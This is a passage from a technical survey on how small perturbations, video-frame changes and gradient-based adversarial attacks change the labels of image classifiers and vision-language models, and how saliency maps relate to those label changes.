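| AFC | 1.0% | 2.7% | 3.4% | 12.3% |

Under a random one-pixel shift, ConvNeXt-L and DINOv2 change their labels less than half as often as ResNet-50. ConvNeXt-L is a newer convolutional network. DINOv2 is a vision transformer, a network that divides the image into patches and relates them to one another, and it was trained on images without labels. Open-CLIP, which was trained to match images with captions, does no better than ResNet-50 despite its far larger training set. The comparison is not quite even, because Shifman and Weiss classified open-CLIP's features by looking up similar images but used a trained linear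 layer for DINOv2.

AFC is a convolutional network whose design guarantees the same output under cyclic shifts, where pixels that leave on one side re-enter on the other. The guarantee does not apply to real camera movement, which brings in new pixels, but AFC still has the fewest flips in the table.

Shifman and Weiss also propose a method that needs no retraining. It scores every possible smaller crop of the image by a fixed rule and classifies only the highest-scoring one. After a small shift, the same crop usually scores highest again, so the network receives identical pixels. For DINOv2, this reduced label flips under the worst one-pixel shift from 6.6% to 1.3% but lowered accuracy by about 1.5 points.

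*Prune-and-Merge* (2026), which is mainly about reducing the computation vision transformers need, gives newer figures for two other transformations. An unmodified ViT-Base, a standard vision transformer, changed its label for 4.7% of images under rotation and 1.1% under mirroring. With the most aggressive pruning in the comparison, these rates rose to 45% and 35%. Each transformation is a single change to the original image, so the figures don't measure label changes between steps of an ImageNet-P rotation sequence.

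### Neighbouring video frames

Video contains natural perturbations, so no one has to simulate them. *Do Image Classifiers Generalize Across Time?* (2019), by Shankar, Dave and colleagues, introduces two datasets of similar video frames, ImageNet-Vid-Robust and YTBB-Robust. They picked one anchor frame per video and took up to ten frames on either side, about 0.3 seconds each way. Neighbouring frames can differ a great deal if the camera or the object moves quickly, so four expert annotators removed frames that had the wrong label or looked noticeably different from the anchor. This removed about 19% of the pairs of anchor and neighbouring frames and left 3,139 sets across the two datasets.

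The measure used for ImageNet-Vid-Robust and YTBB-Robust is stricter than a flip probability. It compares ordinary accuracy on the anchor frames with accuracy when a set of frames counts as correct only if the classifier labels every frame in it correctly. The median drop was 16 points on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and 10 on YTBB-Robust. The 10-point figure looks low as a summary of all the models, because most models in the appendix lose 13 points or more on YTBB-Robust.

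The accuracy of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet fell from 67.5% to 52.5% on the first dataset. The lower figure counts a set of neighbouring frames as wrong if any one of them is misclassified, so the drop does not mean that 15% of those frames were misclassified. If each of 20 frames had an independent 1% chance of an error, 18% of sets would contain at least one. An earlier video study found a loss of only about 3%, and Shankar and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to that study's more lenient measure.

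Unfamiliar material does not fully explain the drop. Further training on video frames raised ResNet-50's anchor accuracy to 80.8%, but the drop stayed at 15.1 points. Training with added noise, blur or compression also helped little. Without the human review, the drop for the best classifier would have been only one or two points larger, so obvious changes between frames explain little of it.

These results leave out some label changes. The datasets use 30 and 22 broad classes, and Shankar and colleagues mapped ImageNet's narrower classes onto them, so a switch from one breed of dog to another doesn't count as a change.

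### Vision-language models

A vision-language model takes an image and a question and writes an answer, often after several sentences of reasoning. In *Looks the Same, Answers Differently*, Jung, Jeong and colleagues (2026) tested whether slight changes to the image alter the final answer to multiple-choice questions. For their main comparison, they used physics questions and brightened or darkened the image by a factor of about 1.4 to 1.6.

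| Model | Correct on original images | Images with an answer flip |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 93.2% | 9.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.8% | 21.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 68.3% | 47.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 47.8% | 62.4% |

Jung and colleagues altered each image 15 times and counted it if any version changed the answer, so the last column can be much higher than the chance of a flip on a single altered image. For GPT-5.5, that chance could be anywhere from 0.64% (if every affected image flipped once) to 9.6% (if it flipped every time). *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) avoids this ambiguity by reporting flips per pair and per image separately. The two open models, Qwen and Gemma, ran with deterministic decoding, but a hosted model whose answers vary from run to run could produce some flips even on 15 identical images.

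Compression and blur had similar effects to exposure. On the physics questions, saving the image twice as a JPEG flipped 43.6% of images for Qwen and 66.4% for Gemma. Motion blur on questions about robot scenes flipped 16.8% for Qwen and 33.0% for Gemma, and defocus blur on medical images flipped 44.3% for Qwen and 38.5% for Gemma.

The changes often begin with a single token (a word or part of one). The model writes its answer one token at a time, so a different token can change the rest of the reasoning. Jung and colleagues found that 93% of the tokens at which two runs diverged had a gap of less than 0.3 between the two highest token probabilities, compared with 12% of other tokens. Such a gap resembles a small margin in an image classifier, but confidence on the original image hardly predicted which answers would flip, because a long answer contains many tokens with small gaps.

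Here too, perturbations that flipped the answer moved the model's internal values about as far as those that did not (15.2 against 15.6), but in different directions. Jung and colleagues used this to build a correction, FlipDir. It finds the eight main directions in which answer-changing perturbations move the internal values, and weakens movement along them whenever the choice of next token is close. For Qwen on the twice-compressed physics images, FlipDir restored the first answer, right or wrong, in 66% of flipped cases and kept it in 87% of the others. Across all 18 settings, its combined score was on average 2.8 points better than that of the strongest existing method.

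### What flip counts leave out

A flip count records neither the classes involved nor their order. For example, the label sequences A, A, A, B, B, C and A, A, A, B, B, A both contain two flips between neighbours, but the first ends in a third class and the second returns to the original. Most of the studies above report little about the classes or their order. Azulay and Weiss, Zhang, and Shifman and Weiss all illustrate instability by plotting the probability of the correct class, which shows when that probability drops but not which class replaces the correct one. Shankar and colleagues give one example that names the classes, in which an object detector's label changes from fox in the anchor frame to sheep in a nearby frame.

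A flip count also doesn't depend on whether the first label was right. A classifier that labels every image a dog has a flip probability of zero, while correcting an initial mistake counts as a flip. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026) separates changes from correct to wrong from changes from wrong to correct in vision-language models. On MMBench, a general test of image understanding, mild distortions turned correct answers wrong 1.7 times as often as they turned wrong answers correct, and severe ones 3.6 times as often. On the harder MMMU-Pro, the ratio rose only from 1.2 to 1.6. These ratios exclude changes from one wrong answer to another.

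## Label changes under optimised perturbations

Noise and camera movement change a label only if they happen to close the margin. An attacker with access to a classifier's gradients can close it deliberately by calculating, at each step, which small change to the pixels would alter the class scores most, and applying it. The successive images form a perturbation sequence. The step at which the label changes and the class it changes to depend on what the attacker optimises.

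### Projected gradient descent

Attackers usually optimise the cross-entropy loss, $L(x, c) = -\log p_c(x)$. It is zero when class $c$ has a probability of 1 and grows as that probability falls. Untargeted PGD raises the loss of the correct class $y$, which drives its probability down. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, gives the update in essentially this form:

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi_{\varepsilon}\big(x_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x_t, y))\big).$$

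This form of projected gradient descent (PGD) performs gradient ascent on the loss. The sign function discards the size of each derivative, so every pixel value with a nonzero derivative moves up or down by the same amount $\alpha$. The projection $\Pi_\varepsilon$ then limits each value's total change from the original to $\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 8$ and $\alpha = 2$, a value reaches its limit after four steps in the same direction and stays there unless the derivative changes sign.

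Targeted PGD lowers the loss of a chosen class $k$ instead:

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi_{\varepsilon}\big(x_t - \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x_t, k))\big).$$

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) described both forms in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*. They started from the unchanged image, whereas Durgule starts from a random point within the budget. They changed each pixel value by 1 per step on the 0–255 scale and took enough steps to reach the edge of the budget, such as 10 steps for a budget of 8. They used the class with the lowest probability on the original image as the target.

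### Which class an untargeted attack reaches

Kurakin and colleagues wanted a target because untargeted attacks on ImageNet tend to produce dull mistakes, such as one breed of sled dog for another. The gradient of the loss suggests why. Differentiating $-\log p_y$ gives

$$\nabla_x L(x, y) = \sum_{c \neq y} p_c\,(\nabla z_c - \nabla z_y).$$

Each term in the sum is the direction in which class $c$ gains fastest on the correct class, weighted by the current probability of $c$. With the logits from the first section (6.0 for tabby cat, 5.5 for tiger cat and 2.0 for boxer dog), the direction towards tiger cat has 33 times the weight of the direction towards boxer. A network usually gives most of its remaining probability to classes that resemble the correct one, so the attack initially moves the image towards those classes. For a targeted attack, the same calculation gives a weighted sum of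 the directions in which $k$ gains fastest on each other class, with the largest weight on whichever class is currently most probable.

For the four-pixel classifier from the second section, the two forms of attack differ only in how they change the second pixel. Each step changes every pixel by 0.05. The untargeted attack darkens the first pixel and brightens the other three. The attack aimed at C also darkens the second pixel, because brightening it raises B's score most.

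| Step | Untargeted: A, B, C | Top class | Aimed at C: A, B, C | Top class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.60, 2.60, 1.70 | A | 3.60, 2.60, 1.70 | A |
| 1 | 3.45, 2.80, 2.10 | A | 3.35, 2.40, 2.00 | A |
| 2 | 3.30, 3.00, 2.50 | A | 3.10, 2.20, 2.30 | A |
| 3 | 3.15, 3.20, 2.90 | B | 2.85, 2.00, 2.60 | A |
| 4 | 3.00, 3.40, 3.30 | B | 2.60, 1.80, 2.90 | C |
| 5 | 2.85, 3.60, 3.70 | C | 2.35, 1.60, 3.20 | C |

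The untargeted attack changes the label from A to B and then to C, while the targeted attack changes it directly from A to C. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the projection stops the untargeted sequence at step 4, and the final label is B. With $\varepsilon = 0.25$, the final label is C. The untargeted loss depends only on A's probability, so it does not favour keeping the label at B once A is no longer the most probable class.

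The tendency towards similar classes is weaker for large steps. Wei, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples in Deep Learning*, attacked handwritten digits with a single untargeted step of 0.2. The new labels were very unevenly distributed, but they were often not the digits that look most like the original to a person. Of the images of a 4, 57% became an 8 and only 8% a 9. Images of a 9 became a 2 in 34% of cases, a 7 in 21% and a 4 in 5%. A single large step follows the gradient at the original image well past the point where it is reliable, so these figures are weak evidence about attacks that take many small steps.

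Some untargeted attacks explicitly choose a target class. According to *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* (2024), DeepFool and the later FAB attack use a linear estimate to choose the target again at every step, while MALT does this once, at the start.

### A ten-step attack on a digit

Wei and colleagues also recorded the logits during a targeted attack on an image of a 1, with 8 as the target. The attack is not PGD. At each step it scores every pixel with what its inventors called an adversarial saliency map, which differs from a class map because it combines the target's gradient with those of all the other classes:

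$$S_i = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \dfrac{\partial z_k}{\partial x_i} < 0 \ \text{ or } \ \sum_{c \neq k} \dfrac{\partial z_c}{\partial x_i} > 0,\\[2ex] \dfrac{\partial z_k}{\partial x_i}\,\Big|\sum_{c \neq k} \dfrac{\partial z_c}{\partial x_i}\Big| & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

In the attack's saliency map, a pixel scores highly if brightening it would raise the target class's logit and lower the sum of the other nine. The attack sets the highest-scoring pixel to full brightness and then recomputes the map.

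| Step | Logit of 1 | Logit of 4 | Logit of 8 | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 788 | −697 | −507 | 1 |
| 1 | 490 | −430 | −318 | 1 |
| 2 | 329 | −288 | −339 | 1 |
| 3 | 268 | −156 | −557 | 1 |
| 4 | 228 | −99 | −617 | 1 |
| 5 | 171 | −66 | −591 | 1 |
| 6 | 160 | −74 | −564 | 1 |
| 7 | 119 | −58 | −497 | 1 |
| 8 | 94 | −47 | −443 | 1 |
| 9 | −119 | −2 | −57 | 4 |
| 10 | −148 | −34 | −11 | 8 |

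The label stays 1 for eight steps, then becomes 4 at the ninth and 8 at the tenth. By step 8, the lead of 1 over 4 in the logits has shrunk from 1,485 to 141. Softmax still turns a gap of that size into a probability of practically 100% for label 1, so the coming change is visible in the logits but not in the probabilities.

Wei and colleagues call the logits much smoother than the probabilities. That fits classes 1 and 4 over the first eight steps, but the logit of the target, class 8, changes unevenly. It rises, falls to −617 at step 4, and at step 8 is only 64 higher than at the start. In the next step it jumps by 386, while the logit of class 1 drops by 213. The lead of class 1 over the target widens from 668 to 845 between steps 2 and 4, even though the attack succeeds soon afterwards.

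The scoring rule depends on the target class and the sum of the other classes, so a pixel can score well even if it raises one of the others, provided the rest together fall by more. This is how 4 could become an intermediate label without anyone choosing it. Its logit rose by 695 over nine steps. At step 10 the network gave 8 a probability of 0.9933 and nearly all the remainder to 3, which the table omits. These probabilities imply that the logit of 3 was about 5 below that of 8, closer than the logit of either 4 or 1.

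When the attack could change up to 15% of the pixels, it got 97% of 1,135 images of a 1 classified as 8, but only 0.1% classified as 0. Success also depended on the direction of the change, as 94% of the 9s were classified as 7s but only 21% of the 7s were classified as 9s.

The order of images in an attack need not be an order of increasing distortion. Carlini and Wagner's targeted attack minimises

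$$\lVert x' - x \rVert_2^2 + a\,\max\Big(\max_{j \neq k} z_j(x') - z_k(x'),\, -\kappa\Big),$$

where $x'$ is the attacked image, $a$ sets the balance between the two terms, and the second term stops changing once the target leads by $\kappa$. Mackowiak, Köthe and colleagues (2020), in *Generative Classifiers as a Basis for Trustworthy Image Classification*, drew the paths of such attacks for a classifier that places each image at a point in an internal space and labels it by the nearest class centre. They forced the centres of ten classes into a plane, so that the drawing could include the real boundaries. The attacks first crossed into the target's region until they had the required lead, and then moved along inside it to reduce the perturbation, occasionally stepping out for a single iteration. The last image of such a sequence can therefore be closer to the original than the one at which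 the label changed.

### Steps to failure

Most evaluations report only whether an attack has succeeded by its last step. Durgule recorded the whole path of PGD on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small greyscale pictures of clothing in ten classes. He trained three versions of one small convolutional network. The first was trained on ordinary images only. The other two were trained adversarially, with half of the training loss coming from images that PGD had just attacked. The attack budgets for these two were 0.1 and 0.2, which are large (about 26 and 51 on the scale from 0 to 255).

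| Training | Accuracy on clean images | Under attack, budget 0.1 | Under attack, budget 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial, 0.1 | 86.0% | 73.0% | 8.4% |
| Adversarial, 0.2 | 84.4% | 75.3% | 68.2% |

These accuracies use the worst result from three random starts. For the paths, Durgule ran PGD once on each of 3,000 correctly classified images per model, for 20 steps of a quarter of the budget each. Steps to failure is the first iteration, counted from zero, at which the predicted label differs from the true one, so an image that fails after the first update has a value of 0. This measure does not include the new class or any later return to the true class.

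At a budget of 0.1, the ordinary model failed almost entirely at step 0. Durgule describes the failures of the model trained at 0.1 as scattered, with some images failing early and others lasting many steps. With the model trained at 0.2, a large share of images lasted to the end. He reports these results in a histogram, without averages.

Durgule also recorded the mean loss at each step and the cosine similarity between successive gradients, which is near 1 when the attack keeps moving in the same direction. The final losses of the two adversarially trained models were 0.388 and 0.440. Early gradient similarity was 0.758 for the model trained at 0.1 and 0.198 for the one trained at 0.2. He concludes that loss and gradient alignment describe the path of the optimisation but do not measure robustness, and that the number of steps to failure distinguishes the models more clearly.

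An image's loss only partly determines whether the classifier labels it correctly. If the loss is below 0.69, the correct class has more than half the probability, so it must rank first. With ten classes, a loss above 2.30 means that the correct class has less than a tenth of the probability, so another class must rank higher. Between these values, the label can be right or wrong. A mean loss of 0.40 could come from a set in which every image has a loss of 0.40 and is classified correctly, or from one in which 90% of the images have a loss of 0.1 and the other 10% have a loss of 3.1 and are misclassified. Gradient similarity differed greatly between the two models, but it was lower for the more robust one, so a steady gradient direction does not indicate robustness.

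Durgule contrasts the two models' similar loss curves with a gap of 60 percentage points in their accuracy. This comparison is weaker than it looks because the curves come from a budget of 0.1 and the gap from a budget of 0.2. At 0.1, the accuracies differ by only 2.3 points, so similar losses are unsurprising, and steps to failure cannot separate the models by much either. Dividing accuracy under attack by clean accuracy suggests that, at this budget, about 85% of initially correct images survive for one model and 89% for the other, even when the attack uses three starts. Durgule also recorded paths at 0.2, which would have been a better test.

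### Lines of adversaries

PGD recomputes its direction at every step. A perturbation with a fixed direction can also produce several labels if its strength varies. Wei and colleagues scaled one gradient-based perturbation of a handwritten 1 to three strengths, and the network labelled the results 1, 7 and 8. Fort (2023), in *Multi-attacks*, turned this accident into a design. He looked for a single perturbation $P$ such that adding it once, twice, three times and so on to an image $X$ gives a prescribed list of classes $c_1, \dots, c_n$. The loss is the average cross-entropy over all the points on the line:

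$$\mathcal{L}(P) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} -\log p_{c_i}(X + iP).$$

Fort lowered the loss with Adam, a standard gradient method. The images are not independent, because any change to the perturbation $P$ moves the fifth image five times as far as the first.

In the main example, $X$ is a CIFAR-10 picture of an aeroplane, and the classifier is a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. With the optimised perturbation $P$, the classifier labels $X + P$ through $X + 5P$ as classes 111, 222, 333, 444 and 555 respectively, numbers chosen for their pattern. Each label also holds for nearby non-integer multiples of $P$.

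Two features of this example limit comparisons with ordinary attacks. First, the perturbation is large, because Fort's loss puts no limit on its size, the picture has only 32 by 32 pixels, and the last image has five times $P$ added. Fort found that higher resolutions need smaller changes per pixel, although even those were well above the usual 8/255. Second, the network misclassified the unperturbed aeroplane as class 364, ImageNet's three-toed sloth, presumably because it had not been trained on such small pictures enlarged to its input size.

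A second line, at a higher resolution, starts from an image that the network labels "container ship". The text gives nine steps, but the caption lists ten, from $X + P$ to $X + 10P$, which matches the number of classes it lists (0, 100, 200 and so on up to 900).

A linear classifier could produce lines like Fort's only if the classes appeared in descending order of their original logits, as A, B and C do in the four-pixel example. Its logits change at constant rates along a line, so a class that becomes the top one must have started with a lower logit than the class it replaces. Five arbitrary classes would be in this order by chance once in 120 cases, and ten once in 3.6 million. Fort's lines therefore depend on the bends in the network's function, as returning labels do.

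The same method can also keep a label fixed. Fort optimised a perturbation of a bird picture so that all multiples from $P$ to $60P$ gave "nematode", and the label held until about $160P$. With two perturbations, he controlled the labels across a plane of images, $X + aP_x + bP_y$. On a grid of 288 points, those labelled "laptop" form the letters AGI and those labelled "turtle" form a picture of a tortoise, against a background of "daisy". A linear classifier could not produce this pattern, because each class would fill a single convex region of the plane.

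### How many class regions surround an image

In a related experiment, Fort optimised a single perturbation $P$ that, when added to many different images, had to send each to its own randomly chosen class. At 224 by 224 pixels, this worked for every image in batches of up to about 160. Larger batches produced more successes in total, but the optimiser may have favoured the easier images.

His estimate runs as follows. Suppose that $N$ regions of high confidence surround each image, and that a perturbation reaching one of them lands every other image in some such region too. If the classes of these regions are random, one perturbation sends $n$ images to their $n$ targets among $C$ classes with probability $(1/C)^n$. For at least one of the $N$ choices to succeed, $N(1/C)^n$ must be at least 1, so the largest possible $n$ gives

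$$N \approx C^{\,n_{\max}}.$$

With 1,000 classes and 100 images, $N$ is $10^{300}$. Fort writes $10^{\mathcal{O}(100)}$, meaning an exponent in the hundreds or so, and argues that no defence could add that many neighbouring images to its training data.

The estimate assumes that all classes are equally likely, whereas the digit attacks above reached some classes far more often than others. It also doesn't specify the size of the neighbourhood, although a larger one would contain more regions. More fundamentally, the classes of different images may depend on different parts of $P$. If the label of one image changes only when the first pixel gets brighter, and the label of another only when the second does, there are two regions around each image, but a single $P$ can produce any of the four combinations of labels. With $n$ such images there are $2^n$ combinations and still only two regions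 around each image, while the formula would give $2^n$ regions. A ResNet-50 has 150,528 input values, which leaves many ways to change the labels of 160 images separately.

The figure is also hard to reconcile with the finding by Fawzi and colleagues that a path can connect images with the same label without leaving their region. If that holds for attacked images too, a classifier with 1,000 classes has about 1,000 regions, and the regions Fort counted would be areas of high confidence within them. Fort presents the calculation as a toy model and asks for more rigorous theory. No one appears to have published an independent test of it. His other experiments show that averaging the logits of several networks reduces the number of images that one perturbation can redirect, and that training on random labels increases it. Neither result is direct evidence about the number of regions.

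### Interpolation in adversarially trained models

In most of these sequences, a person sees the original object under growing noise while the label moves through unrelated classes. Adversarial training can change what the person sees. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) ran PGD on ordinary and adversarially trained networks, with budgets large enough to alter the images visibly. The resulting images looked like noisy versions of the originals for the ordinary networks, but often looked like members of another class for the adversarially trained ones.

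Tsipras and colleagues then mixed the original image with the attacked one in changing proportions. The mixed images formed a plausible transition from one class to the other, which until then had mostly required generative models. Unlike Fort, they optimised only the attacked image.

The budgets were much larger than in ordinary attacks. On a version of ImageNet with a few broad classes such as dog, bird and fish, the $L_2$ budget was 40, compared with 1 during training. On CIFAR-10 it was 4.7, compared with 0.314. Tsipras and colleagues note that changes of this size can alter what a picture shows, in which case a new label is not a mistake. Their evidence is a selection of example pictures that readers judge by eye. They did not report where along each line the label changed, so readers cannot tell whether the classifier switches at the point where a person would.

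## How label changes and class maps are linked in theory

When a perturbation changes the label, the change in the displayed map combines any movement of the class maps with the switch from one class to another. Suppose the top class is A on image $x$ and B on the perturbed image $x'$. Adding and subtracting B's map on the original image separates the two parts:

$$M^B(x') - M^A(x) = \underbrace{\big[M^B(x') - M^B(x)\big]}_{\text{movement}} + \underbrace{\big[M^B(x) - M^A(x)\big]}_{\text{switch}}.$$

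The movement is the change in the new top class's map as the image changes. The switch is the difference between two class maps on the original image, so a researcher can compute it before perturbing the image. If the label stays the same, the switch is zero and the movement equals the total change in the map.

Some studies are designed to avoid comparing maps for different classes. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) explains the logit of the predicted class, but considers only nearby perturbed images for which the prediction stays the same. *AR2* (Zhang, Wang and Zhao, 2025), a method for repairing networks that fail on corrupted images, compares maps class by class, using every class that ranks among the top few on either the clean or the corrupted image.

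### The maps of the four-pixel example

In the linear classifier used earlier, the gradient of each logit is its list of weights, so the gradient maps are (4, 1, 0, 0) for A, (1, 4, 1, 0) for B and (0, 1, 2, 5) for C on every image, and the movement is always zero. The displayed map still jumps from A's weights to B's at step 3 and from B's to C's at step 5. The cosine similarity between successive displayed maps is 1 while the label stays the same, 0.46 at the first label change and 0.26 at the second.

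The two jumps are contrast maps, (−3, 3, 1, 0) and (−1, −3, 1, 5). Multiplying each by the step $d = (-0.1, 0.05, 0, 0.05)$, pixel by pixel, and adding up the products gives the change in the gap between the two classes:

$$\text{B against A: } 0.30 + 0.15 + 0 + 0 = 0.45, \qquad \text{C against B: } 0.10 - 0.15 + 0 + 0.25 = 0.20.$$

These are the amounts by which B gains on A and C gains on B per step. The separate terms show which pixels are responsible. Darkening the first pixel accounts for two-thirds of B's gain on A. Brightening the second pixel reduces C's gain on B, although C's map gives that pixel a positive weight. The fourth pixel contributes 0.25 to C's gain, more than the net gain, yet its value is zero in both maps displayed before C becomes the predicted label.

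With gradient-times-input maps, both parts of the split are non-zero. The table shows the first label change, between steps 2 and 3.

| Map | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A at step 2 (displayed) | 2.4 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 2.9 |
| B at step 2 | 0.6 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 0 | 2.8 |
| B at step 3 (displayed) | 0.5 | 2.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 2.9 |
| Movement | −0.1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
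| Switch | −1.8 | 1.5 | 0.2 | 0 | −0.1 |

The switch is about ten times as large as the movement in $L_2$ length. Each class map sums to its class's logit, so the movement sums to the rise in B's logit, and the switch sums to B's deficit at step 2.

The split depends on the order of the two steps. A researcher could instead follow A's map to the new image and make the switch there, which gives a movement of (−0.4, 0.05, 0, 0) and a switch of (−1.5, 1.65, 0.2, 0). The total change is the same in either order, but the parts differ, so a study that reports them needs to state which image it makes the switch on.

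### Jumps in ReLU networks

A deep network's gradient maps change with the image, but not always gradually. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so its gradient maps are constant within each linear region and change abruptly at the boundaries between regions.

For example, suppose a single unit outputs $\mathrm{ReLU}(u \cdot x + b)$ and adds $v_c$ times this output to the logit of each class $c$. While $u \cdot x + b$ is negative, the unit contributes nothing to any gradient. Once it becomes positive, the unit adds $v_c u$ to the gradient map of class $c$. The logits do not jump, because the unit's output starts from zero. The contrast map between A and B changes by $(v_A - v_B)u$, so a unit that adds equally to both logits changes both class maps but does not change their difference.

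These jumps need not coincide with label changes. In the earlier example of a returning label, A's logit is constant and B's is $2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(t) - 4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(t-1)$. The label changes at $t = 0.5$ and $t = 1.5$, while B's gradient drops from 2 to −2 at $t = 1$. The displayed gradient is 0, then 2, then −2, then 0. The first and last changes are switches, and the middle one occurs while the label stays B. A map of absolute values would not show the middle change, because the value is 2 on both sides.

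Smooth functions can have rapidly changing gradients too. In *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) consider adding a small, high-frequency wave, $\epsilon \sin(mx)$, to a network's loss. This changes the loss by at most $\epsilon$ but its slope by up to $m\epsilon$, which is 10 when $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $m = 1000$. Nearly equal outputs therefore do not guarantee similar gradient maps.

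Grad-CAM is less prone to such jumps in some networks. In a ResNet, only an averaging step and a linear layer follow the last convolutional layer, so the gradient of a logit with respect to that layer is the same for every image. A class's map therefore changes only through the feature grids, which vary continuously with the image. VGG networks have more ReLU layers after the last convolution, so the weights Grad-CAM gives the grids can jump.

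### Maps of probabilities

Some tools compute the map from the probability $p_c$ instead of the logit. To find its gradient, start with the logarithm of the softmax formula:

$$\log p_c = z_c - \log \sum_j e^{z_j}.$$

The derivative of the last term is an average of the logit gradients, weighted by the probabilities, so

$$\nabla \log p_c = \nabla z_c - \sum_j p_j \nabla z_j.$$

The left side equals $\nabla p_c / p_c$. Multiplying by $p_c$, and using the fact that the probabilities add up to 1, gives

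$$\nabla p_c = p_c \sum_{k \neq c} p_k\, (\nabla z_c - \nabla z_k).$$

In *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, Lerma and Lucas (2023) derive an equivalent formula with the quotient rule. In *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers*, Cai (2025) proves the same relation for Grad-CAM maps before the final ReLU. A probability map is therefore a sum of contrast maps weighted by the competitors' probabilities, as in the loss gradient that PGD follows.

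If only A and B have appreciable probability, a single term remains for each:

$$\nabla p_A \approx p_A p_B (\nabla z_A - \nabla z_B), \qquad \nabla p_B \approx p_A p_B (\nabla z_B - \nabla z_A).$$

In this approximation, the maps for A and B are exact opposites, so when a small change to the image switches the label, how much the displayed map changes depends on how the software handles negative values. If it shows absolute values, the map stays the same. If it keeps the signs, every entry reverses sign. If it removes negative values, as Grad-CAM does, the two maps highlight regions that do not overlap.

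The factor $p_A p_B$ also makes these maps strongest when the two classes are tied. The factor is 0.25 when both probabilities are 0.5, 0.23 when they are 0.62 and 0.37, and about 0.01 when they are 0.99 and 0.01.

A third class breaks the symmetry between the probability maps of A and B. At step 2 of the four-pixel example, the probabilities of A, B and C are 0.41, 0.37 and 0.22. The probability map is (0.82, −0.45, −0.33, −0.46) for A and (−0.37, 0.70, 0.07, −0.41) for B. The fourth pixel now has a negative value in both maps because it supports C, although its weight is zero in the logit maps of A and B.

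Real networks show roughly the predicted pattern. *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"* (Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge, 2025) repeated experiments from a paper on contrastive saliency methods. It used a VGG-16 network trained to tell bird species apart, and photographs picked at random from those where the second most likely species had a probability above 0.1. The logit maps of the top two species had much the same layout and differed mostly in intensity, while the probability maps were almost complementary. These are visual judgements of a few pictures, without a similarity score.

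Probability maps can fail altogether for very confident predictions. Cai shows a photograph that a ResNet-18 labels "axolotl" with a probability above $1 - 10^{-15}$. Grad-CAM highlights the animal if it starts from the logit, but not if it starts from the probability. Rounding is a more likely cause than a small factor in the gradient, which scaling for display should remove. Standard single-precision arithmetic rounds such a probability to exactly 1, and the axolotl's own term then disappears from the gradient.

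### What the maps add up to

For some methods, the total of a class map is tied directly to the class's logit. Class activation mapping (CAM), the predecessor of Grad-CAM, applies to networks that end with an average over all positions followed by a linear layer. With feature grids $A^k$ of $Z$ cells each, weights $w^c_k$ and a bias $b_c$, the logit is

$$z_c = b_c + \sum_k w^c_k \Big(\frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} A^k_{ij}\Big) = b_c + \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} M^c_{ij}, \qquad M^c = \sum_k w^c_k A^k.$$

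Exchanging the order of the two sums shows that the average of the map, before any clipping, is the logit minus its bias. *Keep CALM and Improve Visual Feature Attribution* (2021) uses this relation to describe the network, writing the logit as the spatial average of a class's map. Setpal and Liu (2026), in *Improving Context-Shift Robustness of Convolutional Networks via Context-Regularized Cross-Entropy*, use a variant called HiResCAM, which multiplies gradients and features cell by cell. Its maps add up to the logit if the final linear layer has no bias. For single-concept classifiers, *Probing the Probes* (2025) shifts the map so that its total includes the bias.

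For two classes, the relation implies

$$z_A - z_B = b_A - b_B + \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} \big(M^A_{ij} - M^B_{ij}\big).$$

The order of A and B thus depends on the two biases and the average of the contrast map between A and B, not on where in the image the evidence lies. A label can therefore change while the shapes of all the maps barely change.

For example, suppose the biases are zero and the maps have four cells, (8, 2, 1, 1) for A and (7.6, 2, 1, 1) for B. The logits are 3.0 and 2.9. If a perturbation lowers the first cell of A's map to 7.4, A's logit falls to 2.85 and the label changes to B. A's maps before and after the perturbation have a cosine similarity of 0.9997. The displayed map changes from A's original (8, 2, 1, 1) to B's (7.6, 2, 1, 1), which is even harder to notice.

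Clipping negative values with a ReLU can give the class with the lower logit the stronger map. For example, if the unclipped maps of two classes are (3, −2) and (2, −0.5), their averages are 0.5 and 0.75, so the second class has the higher logit. After clipping, the totals are 3 and 2, so the first class has the stronger map.

As mentioned earlier, the entries of an integrated-gradients map add up to the difference in score between the image and the baseline. This follows from the chain rule, which gives the rate at which the logit changes along the line from the baseline $x'$ to the image $x$ as

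$$\frac{d}{d\alpha}\, z_c\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big) = \sum_i (x_i - x'_i)\, \frac{\partial z_c}{\partial x_i}.$$

Integrating both sides from $\alpha = 0$ to $\alpha = 1$ gives $z_c(x) - z_c(x')$ on the left and the sum of the map's entries on the right. The difference between the sums for A and B is therefore their logit gap on the image minus their logit gap on the baseline. If the baseline stays the same throughout a perturbation sequence, its logit gap is constant, so the difference between the sums changes by the same amount as the logit gap on the image. The class with the larger sum need not be the top class, because the other class may have a higher logit on the baseline.

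These totals refer to logits only if the software integrates the logit. Popular tools often do, because PyTorch classifiers usually leave out the softmax step, as Wang and Wang point out in *Why Not Other Classes?*, the paper that Eriksson and colleagues replicated. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) reports that its version of the method scored worse with logits in all nine combinations of dataset and classifier, although the ranking of the methods stayed the same.

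### Scaling for display

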